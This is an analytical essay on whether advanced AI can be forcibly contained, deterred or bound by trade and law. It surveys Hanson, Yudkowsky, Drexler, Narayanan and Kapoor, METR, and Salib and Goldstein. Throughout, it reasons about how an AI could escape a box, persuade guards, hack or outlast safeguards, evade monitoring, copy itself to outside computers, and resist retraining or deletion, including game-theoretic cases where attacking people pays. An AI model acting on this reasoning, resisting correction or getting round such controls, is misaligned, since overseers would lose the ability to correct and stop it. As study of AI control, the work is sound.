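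A one-time pad hides a message using random data that the sender and receiver shared beforehand. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a "yes" or "no", and they have already flipped a coin in secret. If it landed heads, she sends her real answer, and if it landed tails, she sends the opposite. An AI that intercepts "yes" learns nothing about her answer, because the coin was equally likely to have landed either way. More computing power doesn't help, since the message alone doesn't determine the answer. A longer message needs more flips, and Alice and Bob must never use a flip twice.

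The method also requires real randomness. Heninger and Johnson argue that quantum uncertainty makes some events unpredictable at any level of intelligence, so a device that measures such events could replace the coin. But one reader points out in reply that intelligence is about steering events as well as predicting them. A good pinball player keeps the ball where he can control it, without calculating every bounce. Similarly, AIvan could ignore the coin and target Bob, who knows how it landed.

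Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people side channels for this reason. They argue that attempts at persuasion may fail and may expose the AI, and they recommend requiring several people to approve anything important. If an AI had an independent 10% chance of persuading each of five guards, its chance of persuading all five would be one in 100,000. But the guards might share training, weaknesses and a boss. If one argument would work on all of them or on none, five guards would be no better than one.

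*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND paper, objects that ordinary people have already defeated many of the safeguards the paper recommends. It also argues that repeated security reviews could take years, which would be too slow if AI improved quickly. The objection about past failures is strong against any particular installation but weaker against the underlying limits, because an attacker who steals the key to a one-time pad hasn't found a flaw in the mathematics.

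Despite these doubts, the RAND approach has a large advantage, according to the commentary. A box protects people only from the AI inside it, while safeguards around power stations and weapons would protect people from any AI, including one that a reckless company released or a criminal downloaded. The approach is difficult because so many things need protection, including water supplies, nuclear plants and self-driving cars.

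Gruetzemacher wants to use such safeguards to keep a loss of control from becoming irreversible. Robots, for example, would stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorization from equipment that people control, and every large power station would have a physical shutdown that no software could override. The aim is to leave a hostile AI with only uncertain methods, such as persuasion. For these examples, however, Gruetzemacher assumes that systems secure today would also resist a superintelligence, and that assumption is a large part of what the RAND researchers hope to establish.

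### Walls made of hard problems

Most encryption relies on problems that seem too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, because one-time pads require sharing an inconvenient amount of secret random data. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that the mathematical study of hard problems is a firmer basis for judging what AI can do than intuitions about "intelligence". Six months after he published this in April 2026, AI overturned one of the field's central assumptions.

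That assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. A host planning a dinner party, for example, might have a long list of conditions such as "invite Ann, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl". Each condition offers three options, and at least one must hold. The puzzle is to find out whether any guest list satisfies every condition. With *n* possible guests there are 2ⁿ lists, so each extra guest doubles the number to check. According to the hypothesis, cleverer methods could slow this exponential growth but not avoid it in the hardest cases.

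OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

This doesn't by itself break ordinary encryption, partly because growth slower than exponential can still be enormous. Suppose a new method needed 2^√*n* steps. With 10,000 guests, that would be 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would still take about 40,000 years.

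An attacker would also have to turn the encryption into a 3-SAT puzzle, which makes the problem much larger because the puzzle needs variables for the key and for every intermediate step. If there were 20,000 variables, the imaginary method would take about 2¹⁴¹ steps. A common kind of secret key has 128 bits, so trying all 2¹²⁸ keys would be quicker.

The hypothesis never guaranteed that encryption was safe, either, because it concerned the hardest cases of one general puzzle, while a cipher must be hard to break for almost every key. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues more broadly that results of this kind mostly describe how fully general solutions perform as problems grow without limit, so they reveal little about practical abilities. Mathematicians have long known ways to factor large numbers in less than exponential time, and people who use encryption based on factoring have responded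 with longer keys.

The refutation is still a warning to anyone designing a box, because an AI disproved a hypothesis that researchers had assumed in many results about how hard other problems are. Nobody has proved that ordinary encryption is hard to break, so a superintelligence might find a shortcut there too. If it used the shortcut to escape, replacing the encryption afterwards wouldn't help. A one-time pad and the yes-or-no gate don't have this weakness, because neither depends on a problem being hard. Designers should therefore use such methods where failure would be irreversible, and save ordinary encryption for places where they could recover.

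### Whether every system has a fatal flaw

Luuk argues that governments should limit what AIs can control and what they know, and worry less about how intelligent they are. He scores intelligence (*I*), knowledge (*K*) and control (*C*) from 0 to 1, and represents an AI's power to affect the world as *IKC* + *KC* + *C*. The first term represents new discoveries, the second the use of existing know-how, and the third the harm that an agent with enough authority can do even without intelligence or knowledge.

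Suppose an AI has perfect intelligence (1), moderate knowledge (0.5) and little control (0.2). Its total is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Halving its intelligence reduces the total only to 0.35, while halving its knowledge reduces it to 0.3 and halving its control reduces it to 0.2.

Control ranks first in this comparison because Luuk put it in every term. The formula states his view clearly but isn't evidence for it, and he calls the formula a schematic hypothesis. It also doesn't show whether people could keep *C* low. Luuk counts hacking as a way of gaining control, so an AI that was good enough at hacking could raise its own *C*.

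Luuk discusses this objection as the "Universal Exploitability Premise", which holds that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligence will find it. He accepts that if the premise is true, restricting control is ultimately futile and only alignment remains. But he denies that the premise follows from the AI being superintelligent. The AI has to find a flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responds. Whether it can do all this depends on how people have built the particular system.

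This is a good reply to anyone who treats the premise as obvious, but it doesn't show that the defenders would usually win. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the three stages, so its chance of defeating any one system is 12.5%. If it can attack twenty such systems independently and needs to defeat only one, its chance of success is about 93%. Defenders therefore need to have few critical systems or make each one much harder to defeat.

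The premise also applies only to complex systems. The gate's program is so simple that people can check every branch, and a switch that someone must turn by hand has no software to exploit. Luuk similarly recommends physical keys and rules that require several people to approve a critical action, which he calls putting "physics in the loop". He thinks protection is weakest where everything is digital, as with automated bank transfers, because an AI could get past the safeguards and act before anyone responded. He also expects companies to resist the delays these measures cause, for commercial reasons.

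## The case that no single overpowering AI will arise

A slow safeguard is most dangerous when the AI it restrains is far more capable than anything else that could respond. Some writers think no AI is likely to get that far ahead, because they expect many AIs to improve side by side. An AI that turned against people would then face others about as capable as itself. A superintelligence far exceeds the best human minds, but it may not exceed other AIs. If those AIs could restrain it, the factual claim that advanced AI cannot be forcibly constrained would be false, even if people could never restrain it alone.

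### Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeover

The economist Robin Hanson argued against the idea of a sudden AI takeover in 2008, on a blog he shared with Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI built by a small team that can rewrite its own code and improves so fast that it soon outcompetes the rest of the world. They called this burst of improvement "foom".

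Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that seeks investors. It plans to develop tools that help improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and continue until it can undercut most industries at once. The closest real case he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough, because good tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

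Yudkowsky thought AI differed from tools like the computer mouse in how directly one improvement leads to the next. A better mouse saves its inventor some time but doesn't make him cleverer, whereas an AI that improves its own thinking can use the better thinking to find the next improvement.

Hanson also argued from history that pioneers' advantage has shrunk each time the world's capacity to produce things suddenly and lastingly began to grow much faster. This has happened only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals. Early farmers shared the gains about equally with neighbours who copied them and intermarried with them. Edinburgh was among the first places to industrialize, but it never came close to ruling the world, because it needed trading partners and others could copy its methods. Hanson attributed the shrinking advantage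 mainly to information leaking more easily.

Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* calls the record of past jumps in growth a "useful if weak" guide. Dozens of causes of growth have come and gone over the last few million years, with only three such jumps. He therefore doubts that one more cause, an AI's ability to redesign itself, would produce another. Yudkowsky complained that anyone can choose a favourite comparison and refuse to consider others. He preferred to compare AI with the origin of life and the rise of human minds, in which the winners left few or no rivals. Three events can't settle which comparison is right, but they make it reasonable to ask why AI should be an exception.

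They also disagreed about how much an AI would have to grow. Hanson thought the scenario required growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of development up to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology. He said a foom lasting two years would support his argument equally well. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult "but is hardly unheard-of".

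People might therefore still be able to use force in a two-year foom if they noticed it in time. Developments since 2008 support Hanson on this point. The leading AIs come from large companies with enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and several companies stay within months of one another. The information also leaked, since most of their models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

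Hanson's record on timing is much worse. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought AI was probably at least a century away, partly because most innovation consists of many small steps. AIs can already complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, so progress can evidently be fast even when it consists of small steps.

Even in 2011, Hanson said there was a chance that Yudkowsky was right and that somebody should be working on the problem. He disputed only how likely the scenario was. He resembles the forecaster in Yudkowsky's toll-bridge example, who can expect light traffic without objecting to a strong bridge.

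### Caplan's missing premise

Yudkowsky later reduced his case to four statements and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which ones he denied. In his 2016 reply, Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, and that an AI could harm people without hating them, because it could use their resources for its own goal. He rejected the third statement, that AIs might gain ability very quickly or get very far ahead, and said that Hanson had won the debate. He added that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars before his younger son was old enough to drive in ten years, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities within that time.

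Caplan also denied that the fourth statement, that unfriendly AI is a critical problem, followed from the others. He argued that no person or government is automatically nice either, so the conclusion needs the stronger premise that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that premise plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he was no more afraid of them than of the un-nice governments that already exist.

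This comparison depends on Caplan's rejection of the third statement. A hostile government needs soldiers and taxpayers, and it faces other governments of similar strength. An AI far stronger than everything else would have no such limits. One of Caplan's readers also noticed that by accepting the second statement, Caplan had already accepted that people could build a dangerous AI by accident.

Yudkowsky responded with a test of his own forecast. He would be "pretty shocked" if ordinary life were still continuing two years after an AI could match people on every ability that an examiner can test in an hour's conversation. AIs now pass many tests of this kind, though not all, so his forecast may soon be testable.

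### Many services instead of one agent

Hanson and Caplan doubted that one AI would race ahead. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether superintelligent ability has to belong to an agent with its own plans. He expects people to get this ability from a large collection of "services", each of which performs a limited task and then stops. He had already proposed combining specialists that each know very little, but here he allows them to know a great deal.

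His main example is translation. An ideal translation system might have more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any person, because all of it helps in understanding a text. But its only task is to turn one text into another. Training it to do this well and efficiently does not reward it for using computation to plan for the wider world.

Drexler would divide the work of building AIs in the same way. One service would propose designs, others would train and test them, and others would monitor the finished products. Together they could improve AI faster and faster without any AI rewriting itself. Good's intelligence explosion would then happen across an industry. Drexler concludes that the usual picture of an AI in a box with only people outside is unrealistic, because there would be more AI ability outside the box than in it.

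People could use some of these AIs to check others. The usual objection is that the AIs would conspire against the people relying on them. Drexler replies that people can arrange conditions in which a conspiracy is very hard to form:

- many AIs take part, and any one of them can expose the plot;
- they have different training and opposing goals;
- each makes a single decision, without seeing most of what the others do;
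- they don't all know the same facts about their situation.

Suppose an AI designs a vaccine with a hidden flaw, and thirty AI critics trained to find faults examine the design. Each critic is a fresh copy with no memory of earlier cases, and it doesn't know who else is checking. The designer needs all thirty to stay silent, but it can't bargain with them, and promising future favours won't sway a critic that will remember nothing.

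Drexler also considers AIs clever enough to guess one another's existence and settle on the same plot without communicating. He answers that they would also guess that some of the other AIs were different and had the job of catching plotters, so they would recognize the plot as risky.

This argument is a strong reply to the fear that AIs will conspire, but AIs can fail together without conspiring. Ten copies of one critic share the same blind spot, so they are little better than one. Drexler asks for diversity, but a few companies supply most of the leading AIs and train them in similar ways on much of the same text. His plan therefore needs buyers to pay for a variety of AIs even when one product is the best at every job.

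People would also have to decide what to do when the critics disagreed. A hostile critic could raise false alarms about safe vaccines until its owners stopped listening. People do not need to understand everything the designer knows, but they must be able to tell a good objection from a bad one.

The market has only partly followed Drexler's forecast. Companies now sell general models that translate, write software and give advice, and they increasingly sell them as agents that work on long tasks on their own. An owner can still give each copy a narrow task. Drexler thought agents with broad goals would offer "no compelling value", but many customers evidently see value in agents with broad abilities.

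### Civilization as a superintelligence

Drexler's checks work inside a designed system. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), would instead rely on the checks that societies already have. They regard civilization as a superintelligence made up of people and machines. If problems and rewards were passed through a window in a box, an industrial civilization inside would solve vastly more of the problems than one person would.

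This superintelligence has no overall goal. Its members pursue their own ends and mostly deal with one another voluntarily, when each side expects to gain. Peterson and colleagues think this pushes the world, imperfectly, towards changes that help some people and harm nobody. They want AIs with many owners and many purposes to join the same arrangement, so that none can dominate.

Peterson and colleagues, unlike Hanson, agree that a hard takeoff is more likely than a slow one. But they argue that anyone able to give the first superintelligence the right goal could also prevent it from seizing power, and should spread the technology among many owners instead. The designers would then not have to decide what humanity really wants, a question on which philosophers have disagreed for thousands of years. They compare the search for a perfectly benevolent AI to the old search for a perfect ruler,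 which political thinkers gave up when they began asking whether anyone had to rule alone.

The designers would still have to solve part of the alignment problem. If the first superintelligence could seize power, they would have to give it, and every copy they distributed, the goal of not doing so. That goal may be much easier to specify than "do what is best for humanity".

Peterson and colleagues cite civilization's survival of corporations and nation states, which they also count as superintelligences, as evidence that the arrangement works. But corporations and states consist of people, who can refuse orders or reveal secrets. These institutions also need workers and customers. Peterson and colleagues report a growing concern that human skills will have little or no economic value once AIs fully surpass people. AIs might then keep order among themselves and trade with one another while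 leaving people out. The paper suggests giving everyone tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, but those rights would be worth something only if the AIs respected the law, which Hanson also relies on.

Checks among AIs also need secure computers. An AI that can break into the others can take over the AIs that check it, and many independent AIs then become one. According to Peterson and colleagues, engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but businesses have built software worth trillions of dollars on insecure foundations. A small company has little reason to do better, because attackers prefer larger targets. By the time it is large enough to attract them, it can afford to manage the damage without fixing the cause. Peterson and colleagues expected that even a disastrous attack would lead people to spend more on the methods that had just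 failed. Their case for decentralization therefore depends on a shift to secure computers that they doubted would come in time.

### One hostile AI among millions

Yudkowsky's 2001 tables also covered a world of many AIs, any one of which might do severe damage. More AIs mean more defenders, but also more chances for something to go wrong. If each of a million AIs had an independent one-in-a-million chance of turning hostile, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did.

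Whether a single rogue AI could overcome a law-abiding majority depends on what it can attack. In a contest for money or computing power, the majority has far more of both. But an AI that released an engineered disease would need to succeed only once, while the defenders would have to protect everyone.

Drexler proposes preparing defences before anyone builds a dangerous agent. Superintelligent services would invent attacks and defences and test them against each other in simulations that favour the attacker. People would then build the winning defences with a large margin to spare. Drexler argues that an AI has a "superpower" such as irresistible hacking only while it has a near monopoly on the ability, so superintelligence alone would not give an AI such powers in a world that had prepared.

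The defences he describes include constant surveillance of anyone who might be able to build a weapon. Peterson and colleagues estimate that preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. They would prefer a network of automatic monitors that report to people only when they detect something on an agreed list. People who reject the idea that one overpowering AI will arise therefore still need forcible constraints, but these would involve monitoring laboratories everywhere rather than confining a single AI.

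Drexler concedes that if progress became very fast and depended on one company's private tools, that company could pull far ahead of its competitors and hold most of the AI capability. This would be close to the outcome Yudkowsky feared, except that an organization would have the lead instead of a single mind.

### Ability and power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that capability matters less than power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a rival species. People today can do far more than people ten thousand years ago, though their brains are much the same, because they have better tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, and they see no useful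 sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI.

They also doubt that AIs will greatly outperform trained people at predicting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, a gatekeeper is safer than Yudkowsky thinks.

On this view, controlling AI resembles ordinary safety engineering. Operators give a system only the access its task requires, monitor it, and add devices that stop it or return it to a safe state when something goes wrong. For example, an AI that pays a company's bills might have access to one account with a daily limit, and the bank might freeze the account after an unusual payment. Narayanan and Kapoor think such methods can keep people in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AIs.

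Such measures are well suited to an AI that makes mistakes, but one that wanted to defeat them might hack the bank or split a large theft into ordinary payments. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the AI would first need to acquire the power to do so while other people, with AIs of their own, tried to stop it. But owners often give AIs power willingly, and the more capable an AI is, the more they gain by giving it access.

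*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes the technology normal. Electric motors also changed factories slowly, but later motors did not design their own successors, as later AI might. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), side with Narayanan and Kapoor. They trace the idea of a sudden superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s and call its survival a scandal. But an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true, and Good had already described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

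In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) has since defended the view of AI as normal technology "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AIs beginning to improve themselves. Given this condition, his argument can't rule out such a discontinuity, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, but think society will change only as fast as people and organizations can adapt. A new drug, for example, still needs clinical trials, however quickly an AI invents it. They treat alignment as one defence among many and want much more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover. They therefore reject the priority claim. But a hostile AI can ignore requirements such as clinical trials, so the delays that slow useful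 applications will restrain it only where they physically block it.

### Networks that people can open

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers can control an AI through their access to its inner workings. Developers can read every number in a neural network, run it on the same test as often as they like, and change whatever they want, whereas an employer can watch and reward an employee but can't read or rewrite his brain.

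After each batch of examples, training automatically adjusts the network's numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved its answers. Belrose and Pope argue that a secret plot would be unlikely to survive this process, because training would repurpose the parts of the network devoted to the plot for something that improved performance. They put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%.

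Yudkowsky told designers in 2001 to assume that they could not see a hostile AI's thoughts. Full access to a network doesn't quite refute him, because developers can see every part of it without understanding what it means. Training also corrects only what affects the score. If an AI behaves well because it expects its developers to punish anything else, its answers contain nothing to correct. Belrose and Pope reply that plotting against its developers would waste some of the AI's capacity. But an AI that makes plans for its users already has most of what it would need to make its own, so the waste might be very small.

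If they are right, developers can reliably change an AI's goals. That is alignment, and it would reduce the need for containment without making containment any stronger. Their argument also supports external constraint in one respect, because whoever controls the computers can stop, copy or edit an AI regardless of its goals. People would lose this advantage if the AI copied itself to computers they didn't control.

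### Fast but gradual

The evaluation organization METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

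At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold each year. If the trend continued, 27 hours would become 270 hours (almost seven working weeks) after one year and 2,700 hours (more than a year of full-time work) after two.

This is much slower than a hard takeoff within hours or weeks. People have been able to study a long series of weaker AIs, find faults in them and improve their safeguards, which someone facing Yudkowsky's basement project could not do. But he expected the burst to begin only once an AI could strongly improve itself, so steady progress before that point doesn't refute him.

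Progress this fast also weakens the case for relying on other AIs and on institutions. METR had earlier measured a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace, the AI of a company six months ahead would have a horizon 1.8 times as long as its rivals' AIs, but at the new pace the factor would be 3.2. An AI guard six months older than the AI it watches would be behind by the same factor. If lawmakers take two years to pass a rule, the AIs it applies to will have horizons a hundred times as long as those of the AIs they studied at the start. Hanson's year of warning would still be valuable, but by the end of it the AI's horizon might be ten times as long.

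A time horizon doesn't measure the power to overcome opponents, however. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and an AI that fails half the time on a long task would be bad at carrying out a conspiracy. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

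Taking over the world would presumably be an open-ended task, so this weakness offers some protection. But looking for an unfamiliar plot in another AI's work is open-ended too, and the AIs that Drexler would use as critics may share the weakness. A company can still learn from a guard's failure and build a better guard, as long as the new one is ready before the company switches on an AI that the old one can't watch.

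## Whether threats, rewards or agreements could bind an AI

Unlike containment, coercion leaves an AI able to defy people, but it is meant to make defiance worse for the AI than compliance. It can therefore work only on an AI that has something to lose or gain.

### When a threat works

An agent that weighs consequences will comply with a threat when

*p* × *L* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the other side carries out the threat, *L* is the loss the agent would then suffer, and *G* is what the agent would gain by defying the threat.

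Suppose operators threaten to delete an AI if it copies itself to outside computers. Measured by its own goals, the AI would lose 10 units if deleted and gain 5 by copying itself. If the operators have a 90% chance of catching and deleting it, its expected loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it doesn't copy itself. If it becomes better at hiding and the chance drops to 20%, its expected loss under the same threat is only 2, so it copies itself.

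A more capable AI also has more to gain from the outside computers. If it could use them to earn money or design weapons, it might gain 50, and then even certain deletion, a loss of 10, would not deter it. It may also lose more by being deleted, because it could have achieved more, but this matters little if people can no longer catch it.

The operators could threaten a greater loss, which would have to exceed 25 to outweigh a gain of 5 if the chance of punishment is 20%. But they can't do more to an AI than destroy everything it values, and a harsher threat gives it more reason to disarm them first. Bluffing won't help for long either. Deterrence depends on the AI's own estimate of *p*, the chance of punishment, and Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relies on the AI believing something false.

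Promises of reward have a similar weakness. They work if the AI expects people to keep them and can't get the reward more easily by taking it.

Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, conclude that a superintelligence "would not be constrained by promises and threats". It could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and it would need nothing that people could offer. A state can make its citizens cooperate because it is stronger than any of them, but it could not compel an AI far stronger than itself.

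However, this applies only if people can no longer meaningfully affect whether the AI achieves its goals, a condition they state themselves. In that case *p* or *L* is zero, and the conclusion follows almost by definition. It is harder to say whether a superintelligence would be that powerful. An AI might think far better than any person and still depend for years on power stations and chip factories that people run. Yudkowsky's 2001 warning against relying on game theory likewise concerned an AI that could build whatever it needed by itself.

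Yampolskiy and Fox accept that law and trade may be enough to constrain early AIs with roughly human abilities and humanlike minds. They also consider whether an agreement made in that period could last. An AI can offer evidence of its honesty that a person can't, because it can show people its source code. Weak AIs might therefore adopt a provably benevolent character to win people's trust, and people could recheck that character after each improvement. But if an AI became better at faking such evidence than people were at checking it, the evidence would do more harm than good. And if the proof worked, people would have an aligned AI and would no longer need to threaten it.

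### Living under the same law

Hanson thinks people should care less about what AIs want than about whether AIs and people accept the same law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009), he compares choosing future robots to choosing a country. Someone who had to emigrate would want a place where his skills were valued, goods were cheap, and his life and property were safe. He wouldn't look for a nation of short, stupid and sickly people, or choose one by its answers to a values survey. Hanson concludes that people should want capable robots that obey the law and get what they want mainly through trade.

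Hanson expects that robots will eventually be vastly more capable than people, and that people will then have few skills to sell. He compares this period to retirement, when a person no longer needs her neighbours to hire her but still needs them to respect her savings. He thinks people could live comfortably on their investments if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people. Under a shared law, a robot that let others rob people might worry that its own property would be taken next.

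Yampolskiy and Fox reject this later stage because nobody could enforce a law against an AI stronger than the state. Hanson can reply that he expects many AIs to check one another. But even AIs of equal strength could have a law that doesn't protect people. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, notes that Roman law recognized only free male citizens as legal subjects and treated slaves as property. A Roman could take everything from his slave without weakening any citizen's property rights. Retired people have better protection than slaves had, partly because workers expect to grow old themselves. AIs would lack a similar reason to protect people, since they would not expect to become human. Chesterman suggests that the question may one day be whether AIs recognize people under the law.

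Another objection, from one of Hanson's readers, is that if people can build robots that value obeying the law, they could presumably give them other good values too. An AI that obeys only from fear of punishment is being coerced, so the deterrence condition applies. If it obeys because it wants to, its designers have solved part of the alignment problem. Hanson's preference for law still has some merit in that case, because obedience may be easier to check than good values. For example, an inspector can find out whether a factory dumped paint in a river much more easily than whether its owners care about the fish.

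### Trade instead of threats

Hanson leaves open how people and AIs would come to share a law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose starting with rights that companies already have. AIs could make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed them. The proposal is mainly for AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours.

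One argument starts from present law, under which an AI belongs to its owner. If a company's AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. Once replaced, the AI can't achieve its own goals, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the government would side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to disable them as well.

In the model, each side can either attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. A limited attack invites revenge, so each side would try to disable the other permanently. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

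| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked.

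Salib and Goldstein say that the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. The order comes from their assumptions that the winner can use what the loser would have consumed, that fighting destroys resources, and that attacking is better than having to defend. They acknowledge that other games are possible. If peace were worth 6,000 to each side, for example, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent.

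Threatening to punish the AI doesn't solve the dilemma, because it already expects people to destroy it. Suppose it faces an 80% chance of deletion if it behaves and 90% if it doesn't. Only the extra ten percentage points can deter it. If deletion is a loss of 10, they add an expected loss of 1, far less than the gain of 5 from misbehaving. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist George Stigler on the same problem with the death penalty, where a thief who will hang for theft anyway faces no further punishment for killing the witness.

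People could instead promise not to delete the AI but still make it work for them. In the model, people then give an AI that obeys 1,500 units and keep 3,500. The AI does better by obeying than by fighting a war worth 1,000 to it, and people still do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But the arrangement is fragile. If a successful attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to share. The AI would need more than 1,000 of this to obey, which would leave people with less than 3,000. The AI would also doubt the promise, because people could keep its share by breaking their word.

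Trade is different because both sides can gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Without enforceable contracts, whoever delivers first risks getting nothing. If a court can make the other side deliver too, both can expect to gain. Property rights for the AI would stop its owner from confiscating what it earns, and a right to sue would stop people from bargaining by threatening to destroy the AI.

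Salib and Goldstein rely on a long series of small contracts to keep the peace. A contract not to start a war would be useless, since the winner would leave no court to enforce it. In their example, each side gains 3 units per trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side needs some assurance that the other will choose peace. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights in law would help provide it.

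Rights also make threats more effective. If an AI that behaves well faces only a 10% chance of deletion, and one that misbehaves faces 90%, the threat is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which outweighs a gain of 5. A court could also give small penalties for small offences, such as fining the AI or barring it from certain markets. But rights don't help people detect misbehaviour. If the AI hid its misbehaviour well enough to reduce the 90% to 20%, the threat would again be worth only 1.

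Chesterman thinks legal systems could make AIs legal persons but shouldn't do so now. If a driverless car were a legal person, its maker could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. AIs that owned property could pay some damages, but a company would still have an incentive to assign its riskiest work to an AI with few assets. The law would need to keep makers liable as well.

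### How long the bargain would last

The figure of 1,667 trades makes peace look more secure than it is. In the model, an attacker's total payoff is the amount in the table, however much it has already earned. A real AI could probably keep much of what it had gained from trade, including its computers and knowledge, so it would compare an attack only with the trades still to come. If each trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last, it could expect about 1,000 more, worth 3,000 units, and an attack worth 5,000 would be more attractive.

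Salib and Goldstein say that if an AI values distant gains less, peace would generally just require more trades. But if the AI values each trade 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. With these payoffs, peace is the better choice only if the value falls by less than 0.06% per trade. That condition may be easy to meet if people and AIs make billions of deals a year, but much harder if an AI expects people to become useless soon.

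For trade to keep people and an AI from attacking each other, the number of trades must not be fixed in advance. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would do better to attack then instead of trading. Expecting this, each would want to attack one trade earlier, and the same reasoning would carry back to the first trade. A similar but less exact problem arises if the AI can predict when it will stop needing people.

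Salib and Goldstein argue that this time may be far off, even if AIs become better than people at every job. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of income, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. In the same way, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers, because any chip it uses to control a repair robot can't be used to find primes. As the AI gets better at finding primes, it gives up more of them for each chip it diverts to repairs.

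This depends on what the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, so they can work for an AI that is short of chips without using up the chips it wants. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take the world's supply and let people starve.

A lawyer who hires an accountant can't legally seize the accountant's house, but an AI may not be bound by property law. Suppose a technician's work is worth 100 units a day to an AI, but the land and energy that support him would be worth 300. If the AI has to respect his property, it gains by hiring him. If it can take his property without losing anything, it gains more by doing so and letting him die. So the technician's usefulness protects him only if the AI would also lose enough by robbing him.

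War may be destructive enough that both sides would prefer an agreement. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. But if the AI had a 95% chance of winning and war would destroy only 2%, it could expect about 93% from fighting, and people could keep at most 7% by agreement. If the AI were certain to win and war did no damage, people could not keep anything by agreement.

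People could try to ensure that war remains damaging for an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest, for example, a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if people were about to lose. This would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people, who do most of their computing on ordinary chips. But this is another threat, and a capable AI would try to disable the system before attacking.

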